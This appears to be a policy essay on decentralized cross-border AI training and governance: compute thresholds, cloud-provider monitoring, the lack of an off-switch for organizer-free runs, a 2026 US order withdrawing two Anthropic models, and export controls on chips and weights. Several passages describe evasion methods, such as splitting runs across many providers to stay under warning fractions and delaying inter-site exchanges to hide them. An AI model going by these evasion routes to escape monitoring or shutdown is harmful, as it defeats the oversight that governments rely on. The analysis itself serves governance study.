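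Suppose the company rents each of its ten sites from a different cloud provider, and a future law requires providers to report any customer that passes 10²⁶ FLOP. Each provider would record about 14 million chip-hours, or 30 percent of the threshold, and have nothing to report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes one proposal in which providers count each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of the threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. All ten sites would trigger a warning set at 25 percent. If the company used 20 providers instead, each would record 15 percent, too little to trigger the warning.

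Providers could also watch for the exchanges between sites, but Kryś and colleagues note that a developer could delay them by a few training steps to hide any regular pattern. Streaming DiLoCo's steady flow of data would look even more ordinary.

A customer that one provider turns away can go to several others or to another country. Kryś and colleagues judged in 2025 that work on identity checks and monitoring was moving too slowly to deal with the risk. A shared register of large customers would be the most direct solution, but ten governments would have to agree on it, and cloud companies treat such information as confidential.

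### The missing off-switch

Country A can easily halt the example run by ordering the company to stop. The other hosts would find it much harder. If three of them closed their sites after 50 days and the company used a method like Decoupled DiLoCo, the remaining seven would need about 71 days to do the second half of the work, and the model would be three weeks late.

If no company runs the training, there might be nobody to give the order to. Kryś and colleagues describe a peer-to-peer network in which the machines assign tasks, merge updates and check each other's work by themselves. If one machine fails, the others reorganize and continue. Gossip methods and SWARM already provide some of the parts for such a network, but no large run has yet worked without an organizer.

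Training without an organizer would have drawbacks for the participants too. Prime Intellect restored a saved copy of INTELLECT-1 when training became unstable, and Covenant AI lowered the outer learning rate when progress stalled. A network with no one in charge would need some way to make such decisions quickly, perhaps by voting or by a fixed rule. People who have contributed months of computing time to a run might not want to rely on a vote to save it. This is one reason to expect that the largest open runs will keep an organizer, and therefore someone who can shut them down, for some time.

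Stopping the use of a finished model is a separate problem. Once a developer publishes the parameters, nobody can recall every copy. But Kryś and colleagues note that serving a large model to many users still takes specialized chips, usually in data centers that a government can find. Developers are working on a peer-to-peer network for running models, which would remove this way of stopping their use. The danger would be greatest with AI agents that act on their own, since a government might urgently need to stop one that was causing harm.

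### Do thresholds still work?

In autumn 2024, Dean Ball argued in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that split training would undermine rules based on computation. His essay, *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, gave the example of rules requiring data centers to identify their customers. Checking every customer would be a huge burden, so lawmakers exempt those who use less than some amount of computation. Anyone who wants to avoid the check then knows how small to make each piece of a training run, and three or four pieces might be enough.

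Ball listed several questions that were open at the time, including whether a run could span data centers with different owners, how far apart the sites could be, and whether they could use different hardware. Results on these questions from INTELLECT-1, Core Automation's run and Google's test with two generations of chips have since been encouraging, but all three used models far below the frontier.

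The method in his example could evade a threshold for each customer or facility. It is less effective against a threshold for the whole run, because splitting a run increases the total computation it needs. Under Epoch AI's formula, training across ten sites takes 1.57 times as much computation as training at one. A model that would take 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a single data center would take 1.1 × 10²⁶ across ten, enough for SB 53 to apply. A developer trying to stay below a limit on total computation would do better to use one site and hide it some other way.

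Ball had earlier objected, on grounds unrelated to splitting, that a fixed threshold covers more and more small companies as computation gets cheaper. Lawmakers can raise the threshold to exempt them, but developers also learn to get more from the same computation, so models below the new threshold become as capable as those the law was written for. Events have supported his objection. By Kaplan's account, most Claude models of 2026 were below California's threshold and the one in Biden's order, without anybody splitting a run to avoid them.

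The reply to Ball is that governments have other tools. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who research the governance of computing power, told Transformer that officials could simply track the few companies with enough chips. Kryś and colleagues add that those companies can adopt any improvement a decentralized project discovers, and so should keep their lead.

Ball would probably accept much of this. He wrote that he did not worry much about leading companies hiding their runs, and asked what would happen if somebody else did. For now, anyone else would have great difficulty getting the chips. That argument is weaker for reinforcement learning, which is easier to spread out. The EU's count would still include most of that work, because the guidelines cover the computation used to generate private training data, even data that developers later throw away. In a run like INTELLECT-2, the contributors'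 share would therefore count along with the central cluster's, although someone would still have to report it.

### An order to one developer

In June 2026 the US government showed how much it could do without any threshold. An executive order on June 2 set up a voluntary review in which developers could give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly created no licensing requirement, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

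Ten days later, Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, so it had to withdraw the models everywhere, as Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) recounts. According to Lawfare, this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Another Lawfare article, from October 2026, says the models returned on July 1.

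The order, a letter to one company, removed both models from the world market, and it would have done so even if Anthropic had trained them at ten sites in ten countries. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* notes that the order also applied to foreign employees who had helped create and maintain the models. A similar order during training would badly disrupt a cross-border run, since most of the technicians at the foreign sites would presumably be foreign nationals. Commerce later exempted a list of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*.

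This is strong evidence of a government's power over a developer on its own territory, but it concerned finished models that only Anthropic and its partners could run. If Anthropic had published the parameters, people abroad could have kept using their copies. If the models had belonged to an open network with no company behind it, the government would have had no company to send the letter to.

The legal basis is also doubtful. Under US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog questions whether this principle covers people who might later receive a model's answers, when those answers do not yet exist. A court might reject such an order, but Anthropic complied at once, and the Center for American Progress argues that the episode effectively turned the voluntary review into licensing. A developer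 planning a run in ten countries would have to consider what its home government might do, whatever the written rules said.

### Chips and weights that cross borders

Export controls on chips take effect before a run begins. The United States restricts sales of AI chips above certain performance limits, mainly to China, and restricts the machines for making them. American companies design most of the leading chips, so the US government could have some influence over several of the ten sites even if country A were not the United States. Kryś and colleagues expect these controls to stay relevant because a split run needs at least as many chips as a run in one place.

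*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that export controls are hard to enforce because officials have no reliable way to tell where a chip is or who uses it after it is sold. A restricted country can also rent chips abroad or combine many weaker ones that it is allowed to buy. Low-communication training makes both easier, because the chips no longer have to be in one building or all of the same kind. Kryś and colleagues therefore suggest that controls focus more on the memory in each chip and the networking equipment that joins chips inside a server, since every replica still depends on both.

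Controls on weights would affect a cross-border run more directly. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have put the weights of some models on the export control list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. A company that trains in one country can obey such a rule by keeping the finished model at home. With DiLoCo, every site has a full copy of the weights from the first day, and each exchange updates it. Under such a rule, the company in the example would need permission to send weights to nine countries before starting. Any of those countries could also seize a copy.

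It would also be hard to say when the exports began. If the rule covered models above 10²⁶ FLOP, the example run would pass that point after about 33 days. The sites would already have been exchanging updates to a model the rule didn't cover, and the same traffic might now need a license. The rule would be easy to get around if it covered weights but not pseudo-gradients, because a site that already has one version of the weights can use a pseudo-gradient to calculate the next.

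Pipeline parallelism raises the separate question of whether part of a model should require a license, because no site needs the whole model. A middle stage of Pluralis-8B held about a tenth of the parameters, which are useless without the rest. Exempting every stage would let a company send a complete model abroad in pieces, but requiring a license for each one would mean that every volunteer with a gaming graphics card needed a license.
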